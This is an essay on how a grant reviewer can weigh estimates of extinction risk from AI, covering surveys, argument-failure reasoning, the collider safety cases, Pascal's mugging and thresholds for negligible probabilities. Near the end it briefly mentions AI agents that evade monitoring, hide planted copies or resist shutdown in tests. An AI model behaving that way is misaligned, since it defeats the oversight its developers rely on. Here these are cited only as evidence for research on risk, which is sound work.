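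The question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and this version has no deadline. The answers predate the incidents of 2026. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade" instead, which would make the deadline about six years earlier.

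Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", which is a good reason not to rely much on the 10% figure.

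*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the survey question. Language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of discussion of these surveys, so their answers mostly repeat what people have written rather than add 241 new opinions.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tried another approach in 2022. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts on particular dangers exchanged arguments for months with *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting things like elections and wars. Both groups estimated the chance of human extinction from various causes by 2100. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's figure for AI as near 3%, but that was the AI experts' median.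 The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%, and the discussion did little to narrow the gap.

Individual answers differed far more than the medians did. If we leave out seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile across experts and superforecasters was about 1 in a million and the 95th was 37%, nearly 400,000 times as high.

It isn't obvious which group to believe. The experts know more about AI, but people who choose to study a danger are often those who already think it's serious. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

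The Forecasting Research Institute also asks about events that people will be able to check. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040. If progress is rapid, the outcomes of such questions will help show who forecasts well, though only for harms far short of extinction.

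### How much depends on the question

Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance of automating every occupation by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, yet the dates are 56 years apart, and according to Portfolio the researchers don't know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

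The wording of the question affected answers about extinction less than it affected answers about dates. In 2023 AI Impacts used four versions of the extinction question, one of which asked only about the next hundred years. Three had a median of 5% and one had a median of 10%. However, similar answers to four similar questions can still be wrong.

People can also misreport what a survey asked. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported that experts gave a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had actually asked the experts what share of their fellow panellists would say that the world most resembled that scenario, and the average answer was 23%. A discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records the correction.

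Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll is an older example of the same problem. He asked researchers only when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years. Etzioni considered this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that he hadn't asked whether AI was a threat. Russell had given that answer himself and still thought the danger was serious.

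Dafoe and Russell pointed to an earlier survey of the most-cited AI researchers, which Bostrom had used. More than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That survey wasn't quite about extinction either, since something can be bad on balance without killing everyone. The exchange is now mostly of historical interest. Twenty-five years from 2016 is 2041, and the latest survey's date for machines that outperform people at every task is 2042.

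A 10% chance of "catastrophe" may mean something much milder still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, and they judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophe by 2030. But a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. An applicant who cites this study to support a project on extinction is citing the probability of a different outcome.

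| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | The same | Median about 0.4% |
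| Panel of 272 experts | Late 2025 | At least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

### Who answers, and what they know

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 took the survey. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened it. Suppose half of those who replied gave an answer of 5% or more. In principle, the share among everyone contacted could then be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the people who didn't reply would have given such an answer, to 92.5%, if all of them would have.

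Self-selection can produce strange results. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, the audience answered almost the same question that the researchers had answered in 2023. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think its survey was not distorted on that scale. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among people who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so worried activists can't be the cause of that figure.

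This is a strong reply to the objection about selection, but it raises a doubt about expertise. Some of these people couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject. If they give the same median as everyone else, 5% may just be what people say when a question sounds alarming and they don't want to answer zero. AI Impacts discusses the worry that people who aren't used to probabilities may say 5% when they mean something like 0.01%.

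Other researchers objected to the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many questions presupposed the danger. For some questions, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build machines that outdo humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

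Van Erven's complaint is the more serious one for a reviewer. One respondent may have imagined an engineered virus, another a slow transfer of power to machines, and a third the plot of a film. A reviewer can't tell from the average of their answers which of these risks a proposed project should study.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts hadn't included the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she did. Selection also skews the sample in other directions. The latest survey probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to, and people who think AI will never amount to much may not become AI researchers.

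People can also give extinction a 10% chance without thinking about it much. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since people can believe a disaster is possible and still worry more about a more immediate problem.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Asteroid researchers can count craters and calculate orbits, but forecasters of AI extinction risk have no past cases and no well-tested theory, so they rely on their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good record on ordinary questions shows that a forecaster's judgement is reliable on extinction from AI.

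Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that people often used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false, however poor the forecasts are. She also argues that a government can't avoid guessing. If it lets companies build a technology as fast as they like, it is acting on a guess that the harm will be small, even if nobody states that guess as a percentage.

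Her first reply is right but modest, because it shows what researchers believe but gives little evidence that they are correct. The second doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor either. A government that has to guess can still refuse to treat a survey median as a measurement, especially before it restricts what people may do. A funder's decision has lower stakes, and the lack of a reliable estimate can be a reason to pay for one.

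The survey's critics and its organiser both recommend the sort of project that Sandberg was asking about. Dietterich told Scientific American that to get useful answers "we need to fund research to carefully assess each risk and benefit". Grace thinks more dedicated analysis is often a better response to the forecasts than acting on the exact numbers.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Sometimes an applicant or a critic offers a calculation instead of a survey. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Ord, Hillerbrand and the same Sandberg who wrote about silliness, showed why the result may still be far too confident. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. The paper recommended also allowing for the chance of *argument failure*, which means that the reasoning is unsound.

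Let X mean that the disaster happens and A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. An expert report gives only P(X|A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. You trust the report, so you give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, you still think the disaster is unlikely, say 1 in 1,000. The flawed case contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

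The report's own figure hardly affects this total. If another year of work lowered that figure to one in a trillion by the same argument, your estimate would still be about one in a million. Only work that made a flaw less likely, or showed that a flaw would probably be harmless, could lower your estimate.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers never get retracted.

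"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in an argument into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from its heat before anyone knew about radioactivity, and got 20 to 40 million years. The model may leave something out even though the theory is right. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, such as the mix-up of metric and imperial units that caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999. The chance that an argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculation is correct.

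The worst of the bad models they cite came from Los Alamos, whose physicists had earlier worked out that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The laboratory's designers were experts in a hard science and knew that lives depended on the answer. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo bomb to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 million. Fallout fatally injured a Japanese fisherman.

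### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision could destroy the Earth by creating a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists usually replied that particles from space, often with more energy than a collider can produce, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them.

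The safety case for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, used a version of this argument to put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the 2 in a billion limit.

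The argument did have a flaw. We could only observe a universe in which the Earth had survived, so its survival doesn't show that such collisions are safe. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and estimated a risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original figure. So a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is greater than people thought.

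Physicists wrote a better kind of report on whether black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, could be dangerous. They argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, stable black holes made by particles from space would probably carry an electric charge, so the Earth would have trapped some long ago, and it has survived. If that was wrong too, either the black hole would grow too slowly to matter, or others like it would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. There is danger only if all three arguments fail.

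The report gave no probability and concluded that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever". But Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote it, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument can justify that much confidence, because the chance that it contains a mistake is vastly higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

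Ord and colleagues then asked how safe the collider would have to be. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it, where expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the probability of that could be no more than 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low without a further argument, and said the safety report shouldn't settle the question.

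This is the weakest part of their case. Nobody knows the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, as they admit, and 0.15% may well be too high. Physicists could be wrong about black holes in many ways, and nearly all of them would leave the Earth intact. But the calculation shows where the disagreement lies. A more precise estimate from the physicists wouldn't settle it, but an argument that didn't depend on the same physics might.

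Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. This argument works only if someone has first checked for a mechanism. Ord and colleagues also applied their method to their own paper. They calculated that even if the paper had a 90% chance of being wrong, someone who read a one-in-a-billion estimate should raise it to about one in ten million.

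### Claims that the risk is zero

The same formula applies to anyone who says that AI poses no risk of extinction. A claim that something is impossible sets P(X|A) to zero, but it does not change the other half of the formula, which covers the case where the argument is wrong. Dafoe and Russell give a good example of expert overconfidence. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

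Suppose a sceptic argues that software can never pursue goals of its own, and is 95% sure that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, the sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2%. The sceptic's overall estimate is then 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000, which is a hundredth of the latest survey median but not zero. To get down to one in a billion with the same 2%, the sceptic would have to put the chance that the argument is wrong at 1 in 20 million.

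Allowing for mistakes in an argument raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Suppose a reader thinks this argument, if sound, makes extinction 99% likely once somebody builds such a machine. If the reader also thinks the argument has an even chance of being sound, and that extinction would be 5% likely if it isn't, the reader's overall estimate should be 52%.

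Argument failure has much less effect on an estimate in the middle of the range. Ord and colleagues note that it might change a 10% risk to 10.001%. So you can't use it to make the survey figures look more alarming. You also can't apply the formula to those figures properly, because the respondents gave no argument whose soundness anyone could judge.

### Whether 1% is a cautious estimate

The 2% in the last example was invented, and inventing such numbers is easy to abuse. The philosopher David Thorstad calls one version of this abuse the *nontrivial probability gambit*. Someone makes a striking claim, offers little evidence, and then says that it surely has at least a 1% chance of being true. Since 1% of an enormous stake is still enormous, the claim seems to deserve attention.

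Thorstad wrote in December 2025 about arguments for prioritizing the very long-term future. Many of these arguments rely on the *time of perils* hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low for perhaps a million years or more. If that is true, surviving this century could secure a vast future. But if the risk stays high, humanity probably won't last long anyway, so surviving one more century is worth much less.

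Thorstad objects that you can do the same with any story. His example is a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Nobody would give this a 1% chance, and he would put it below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. There are countless detailed stories about the far future, and most of them contradict each other. At most a hundred incompatible stories can have a 1% chance each, so nearly all must have much less. In his view, a bold claim therefore starts with a very low probability, and the person making the claim has to supply evidence to raise it.

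Assigning a claim 1% "to be safe" also has a larger effect than it seems to when it is repeated. If an argument needs three independent claims and each gets 1%, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

Richard Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad quoted, replied that Thorstad had misread him. His figures were only illustrations, and he hadn't been trying to show that the time of perils has a 1% chance. His point was about *model uncertainty*, or not knowing which account of the future is correct. He thinks people often work out what is at stake using only the account they find most likely. Thorstad had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and drawn conclusions from that, but a claim that is probably false can still matter a great deal.

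An example shows how much Chappell and Thorstad agree on. Suppose a project is worth 1 unit on one account of the future and a million on another. If you give the second account a 1% chance, the project's expected value is about 10,000 units, nearly all of it from the account you think is probably wrong. If you give the second account a one-in-a-trillion chance, the expected value is about 1 unit. Chappell is right that you can't ignore the second account merely because it is unlikely, and Thorstad is right that the expected value then depends on whether that account deserves 1% or one in a trillion, which you can't work out from the arithmetic.

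Thorstad replied that anyone worth arguing with already understands how uncertainty works. He and Chappell disagree instead about prior probabilities and who has to defend them. Thorstad thinks claims like the time of perils hypothesis start out very implausible, so their supporters have the burden of proof. Chappell finds some of Thorstad's own confident views implausible, such as his apparent assumption that people won't settle other star systems in the next two thousand years. He says neither side may treat its own starting point as the default and demand that the other refute it.

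One reader of the exchange pointed out that people don't want to die and will probably keep trying to make the world safer, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. This gives us reason to think the time of perils is much more likely than the carols, but it doesn't establish a specific probability.

Chappell seems right about a debate between philosophers, where neither has a special claim to be believed. But a grant applicant is asking for somebody else's money and should have to explain why a probability is 1% rather than a millionth of that. The applicant may not need extravagant claims about the far future, because the death of everyone now alive would be bad enough. A project on AI agents that evade monitoring doesn't have to assume anything about the next million years. If the budget makes sense only because of trillions of future people, the reviewer should ask for evidence about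 them too.

### Writing the estimate down

A reviewer should state the event, the deadline and any condition, such as "if AI progress is rapid", so that readers know what is being estimated, and then give a range instead of a single figure. To see how wide the range should be, the reviewer can put a probability on each of the five premises of the misalignment argument, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply them. The chance that all five hold is 33% if each is given 80%, and 3% if each is given 50%. Few people could say with confidence which set of probabilities is closer to what they believe.

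Next to each end of the range, the reviewer should record where it came from and what is wrong with it. An entry might look like this:

- **Event:** extinction or permanent loss of human control, caused by a misaligned AI system, by 2100.
- **Range:** 0.4% to 33%.
- **Low end:** the superforecasters' median from 2022, which covers extinction only and predates most of the evidence about AI agents.
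- **High end:** the five premises at 80% each, which is one reviewer's judgement.
- **Also considered:** the 10% median from AI researchers in December 2024, who were answering a wider question with no deadline.
- **Most likely flaw:** the premise that a system could prevail over people, which has little evidence behind it in either direction.
- **Would lower it:** company monitoring that finds nearly all of the hidden copies researchers plant, even when the agents try to hide them.
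- **Would raise it:** agents that resist shutdown in realistic tests when nobody has prompted them to.

The reviewer should fill in the last two lines before seeing any results, and say roughly how far each result would move the range. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that the theory had predicted a reassuring result all along. If the applicant can't describe any result that would move either end of the range, the reviewer has learned something important about the proposal. And if the reviewer would make the same decision at 0.4% as at 33%, there is no need to narrow the range further.

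## Deciding whether a probability is too small to count

A reviewer whose estimates range from 0.4% to 33% doesn't need to ask whether the probability is too small to matter. But a reviewer who finds the sceptics persuasive may put the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, or one in a trillion. People routinely ignore chances like that, such as the risk of dying on a drive to the shops. But extinction would kill eight billion people, so a chance small enough to ignore when driving may be too large to ignore here.

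### Big bang, low bar

Price's answer is "big bang, low bar", the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price and Matthew Connelly, then director of the Cambridge centre, set out the reasoning in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They start with the philosopher Heather Douglas's point that well-designed procedures take account of how much harm each kind of mistake does. Emergency rooms run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending one person home with a failing heart is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

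Their main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied them, had warned his managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues spent hours arguing for a delay. Their managers agreed at first, then gave in when NASA officials objected.

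NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per shuttle launch. NASA's engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one. The shuttles flew 135 times and two crews died, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

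Price and Connelly want AI to be far safer than that, and suggest commercial aviation as a comparison. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 800 expected deaths. This is close to the 1,000 expected deaths that Ord and colleagues supposed society might accept from a particle collider.

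The benchmark is a rate per flight, and nobody has said what counts as a flight for AI. If companies release 1,000 systems and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths. The benchmark is also too lax by Price's own principle. An airliner carries perhaps 150 people, so to match the expected deaths from one flight, the chance of killing everyone would have to be about 1 in 530 trillion. Price and Connelly call their figure a "very crude upper bound", but no safety argument could establish a bound anywhere near as low as 1 in 530 trillion.

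### Who has to prove what

In reply to the *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of AI doomsday, Price and Connelly argue that the bar for excluding such a risk is very high, and that nobody has met it in adequate scientific discussion. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to dismiss the risk.

In the Challenger case, the burden of proof belonged on the people who dismissed the danger. Boisjoly had data about a particular seal at a particular temperature, and the people who overruled him wanted to launch the next morning. But if anyone who dismisses a danger must first prove that its probability is below 1 in 10 million, then nobody can dismiss the danger of summoning demons, because nobody has a proof about demons that reliable. There should first be a specific reason to suspect danger, just as emergency rooms test people because they arrive with chest pain.

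Price and Connelly suggest listening to experts, and they point out that many leading AI scientists are worried. That is reasonable, though it would have worked badly in the years when researchers avoided the subject for fear of looking foolish. It is fairer to ask the applicant first for a mechanism and some evidence. Once the applicant has supplied them, a critic who says the risk is negligible is making a claim about its probability and should have to defend it. The critic can still argue that the project is poor without proving anything about the probability.

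### Pascal's mugging

Price's principle also has no floor. If a worse outcome always lowers the bar, anyone can get a story over it by making the outcome worse. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that you should bet on God because heaven would be infinitely good. Bostrom wrote it up in 2009 from informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives a version in which a stranger asks for a little money. In return he promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. With some made-up probabilities, the conversation might go like this:

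1. You think the stranger is lying but can't be completely certain, so you give him a one in a quadrillion chance of telling the truth.
2. You multiply the payoff by its probability to get its expected value. A thousand quadrillion days times one in a quadrillion is 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than the money in your wallet.
3. You decide that you were too generous, and that the chance is really one in a billion quadrillion. The offer is now worth less than a tenth of a second of happiness, so you keep your money.
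4. The stranger multiplies his promise by a billion, and the offer is worth 1,000 days again. He can do this as often as you lower the probability, because promises cost him nothing.

An applicant does something similar by answering every doubt about the probability with a larger number of future people. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad's post on the nontrivial probability gambit, quotes an example from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger imagines a system in which each fixed amount of extra energy doubles the number of happy minds. The blogger says that even at odds of 1 in a trillion, this possibility makes the expected value of the future much higher than an existing estimate of 10⁵² lives.

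The natural reply is that the probability should fall as the promise grows. Any liar can promise more days, but very few beings could deliver them, so a promise ten times as large should be at most a tenth as likely to be true. This is a sensible way to treat strangers, but you have to be sure the probability falls fast enough for every possible promise. The stranger can exploit any doubt about that.

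Another reply is that some other stranger might reward you just as much for keeping your money, so the two chances cancel. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* considers this reply for infinite rewards and says it would be "suspiciously convenient" if such chances cancelled exactly in every case.

### Accepting the gamble

Some philosophers think you should act on even a tiny probability if enough is at stake. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a choice between two charities to which you could give $2,000. One will certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The other researches computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that your donation to this research, and nothing else, would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. If you go by expected value, you should fund the research even if its chance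 of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the malaria charity could save a billion people.

Wilkinson accepts what philosophers call *fanaticism*, the view that a gamble on a large enough finite prize is better than the alternative, however small the probability of winning and however good the alternative. His own intuition is "surely not", but he distrusts it because people are bad at judging small probabilities. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. This is a good reason to distrust a gut feeling about a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, but it isn't a reason to accept fanaticism.

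His stronger argument is that rejecting fanaticism has odd consequences too. Suppose you reject it because you think extra happy lives add less and less value as their total number grows. Then whether a gamble is worth taking today may depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, and a funder ought to look into that before deciding.

Accepting fanaticism could have very bad consequences. Barrett argues that it would commit us to always chasing tiny chances of infinite value, since nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible. In Kosonen's story, Satan offers each planet a coin toss that will almost certainly land tails. Tails brings fifty years of agony, and heads brings a vast amount of bliss. The inhabitants of every planet calculate the expected value and accept, so the universe almost certainly ends up without joy. An applicant who studies AI shouldn't welcome fanaticism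 either, because a fanatical funder would give the money to positronium research.

### Ignoring chances below a threshold

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues instead, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested this in a letter of 1714. The approach requires a *negligibility threshold*, a probability below which you leave a possibility out of the decision. Monton sets his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Someone who uses that threshold can walk past the stranger if his story seems less likely than that.

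But Barrington (2022) objects in *Deontological decision theory* that whether a possibility falls below the threshold depends on how you divide things up. Suppose you think extinction from AI has a 1% chance, and you divide it into 10 million equally likely stories, each with its own date, company and kind of failure. Each story then has a chance of one in a billion. With a threshold of one in a million, you would ignore all 10 million stories, and so ignore a 1% risk.

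Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a possible fix in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, though they don't think it works in the end. You rank outcomes by how good they are and ignore the worst ones only if the chance of getting something *that bad or worse* is below the threshold. The 10 million stories all end in extinction, so you add their probabilities, and the total is too high to ignore.

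The repair doesn't help when many people each make a small difference. According to the forum post *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, $1 billion spent on AI safety might cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If that money were split into a thousand equally effective grants of $1 million, each would cut the risk by 1 in 100 million. A funder who ignores probabilities below one in a million would refuse each grant but approve the whole programme. Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the working paper the post summarises, that ignoring small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for protecting the far future.

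Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists further objections, including that any particular threshold is arbitrary. It defends a more modest rule of rounding a probability down to zero when your evidence is too coarse to distinguish it from zero. Just as bathroom scales can't detect the loss of an eyelash, nothing we know about strangers can show whether one in a quadrillion is a better estimate than one in a sextillion. This seems the most useful kind of threshold for a funder. It doesn't justify ignoring AI, because although the evidence there may be too coarse to separate 1% from 10%, neither is close to zero.

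### Why every view has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas show that nobody can avoid these problems just by choosing a cleverer rule. In their example, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

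There are three ways to respond, and all of them are hard to accept:

- **Recklessness:** you take every swap, and give up a certain good for almost no chance of a better one.
- **Timidity:** at some point you refuse a swap, although the prize could be as large as you like and the extra risk is tiny.
- **Non-transitivity:** you say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last isn't better than the first. You then have to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

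A threshold is a form of timidity, and it doesn't protect you from the devil's offer. With a threshold of one in a million, you would still accept the first 13,808 swaps before one seemed too risky. By then you would have traded a certain year of life for a ticket with about a one in a million chance of working.

Timidity also has implausible implications in cases that don't involve devils. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on and saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but with a 1% chance of failing after it switches on, in which case it will still save 999. This is obviously an improvement. The engineer then offers 100,000 lives, or 998 if the machine fails, and continues making similar changes until a failure would save nobody. If the machine switches on, each change loses at most one life and almost certainly saves ten times as many as before.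 The final machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people, but a timid theory can imply that it is no better than the original.

Beckstead and Thomas don't say which drawback to accept. Funders can't show that their own rule is any better just by finding an absurd consequence of someone else's.

### How small a probability anyone can establish

The discussion under Sandberg's Practical Ethics post includes a rule of thumb for when a risk is too small to worry about. If its probability is below 1 in 7 billion per year, it amounts to less than one expected death per year, even if it would kill everyone. This figure is based on the 2012 population of about 7 billion, and would now be about 1 in 8 billion. Unlike most thresholds, this one has a clear reason behind it, but it counts only people who are now alive.

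It is very hard to show that a risk is that small. Any argument may be flawed, so by the same comment's estimate you would need at least three or four independent arguments, each 99.9% certain. If three such arguments are independent, the probability that they all fail is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which isn't quite low enough. A fourth lowers it to one in a trillion. But arguments that share a mistaken assumption can all fail together. Nobody has even one argument about superintelligence that most experts would call 99.9% certain, so critics don't know enough to say that the risk is below 1 in 8 billion.

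In a 2012 paper, "Small Theories and Large Risks", the astronomer Milan Ćirković asked a related question: how much should we care about fringe physical theories that predict large risks? Suppose you give such a theory a one in a million chance of being right, and it implies a 10% chance that some experiment will destroy the Earth. The risk is then 1 in 10 million, which is Price and Connelly's benchmark. But there are countless fringe theories, and another might imply that the experiment is our only protection. A physicist could reasonably spend an afternoon looking for the flaw in such a theory, as Bethe did with burning nitrogen, before anyone considered cancelling the experiment.

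### People now alive and people who might live later

How much is at stake depends heavily on whose lives you count. Bostrom counts future generations. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then be worth 100 million lives. If you count only the 8 billion people now alive, the same reduction is worth 80 lives.

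Bostrom's method can make almost any chance look important. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, as in his other estimate mentioned earlier, a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of saving them is worth 10²² lives, over a trillion times as many as there are people today. A funder who accepts this calculation is in the same position as the person talking to the stranger.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley instead base their argument on people now alive. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Their argument limits the stakes to 8 billion deaths, so a small enough probability would still make a risk negligible.

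Thorstad thinks the argument from future generations greatly overstates what is at stake, partly because a long future has many chances to end early. *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”*, a critic's reply to him, illustrates this with a future of a billion years, which contains a million periods of a thousand years. Even if the risk of extinction in each period is only 0.001%, the chance of surviving them all is about 0.0045%.

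Making this century safe also gains us less if the risk continues in later centuries. Suppose every century carries a 10% risk of extinction. Humanity will then survive nine centuries on average, counting this one. If we remove all the risk from this century but none from later ones, the average rises to ten, a gain of only one century.

The answer is very different if the danger is temporary, as the time of perils hypothesis claims. If the risk of extinction is 10% this century and one in a million in every later century, making this century safe adds about 100,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad considers the hypothesis very improbable, but his objection doesn't affect the argument based on people now alive. A 10% risk of extinction this century would mean 800 million expected deaths even if no one were going to live after this century anyway.

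### Where these disputes stop mattering

The table shows how many deaths to expect at different probabilities of killing all 8 billion people.

| Probability of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250 | 32 million | Superforecasters' median for AI by 2100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | Price and Connelly's benchmark |
| 1 in 8 billion | 1 | The rule of thumb, with today's population |
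| 1 in 2 quadrillion | 0.000004 | Monton's threshold |

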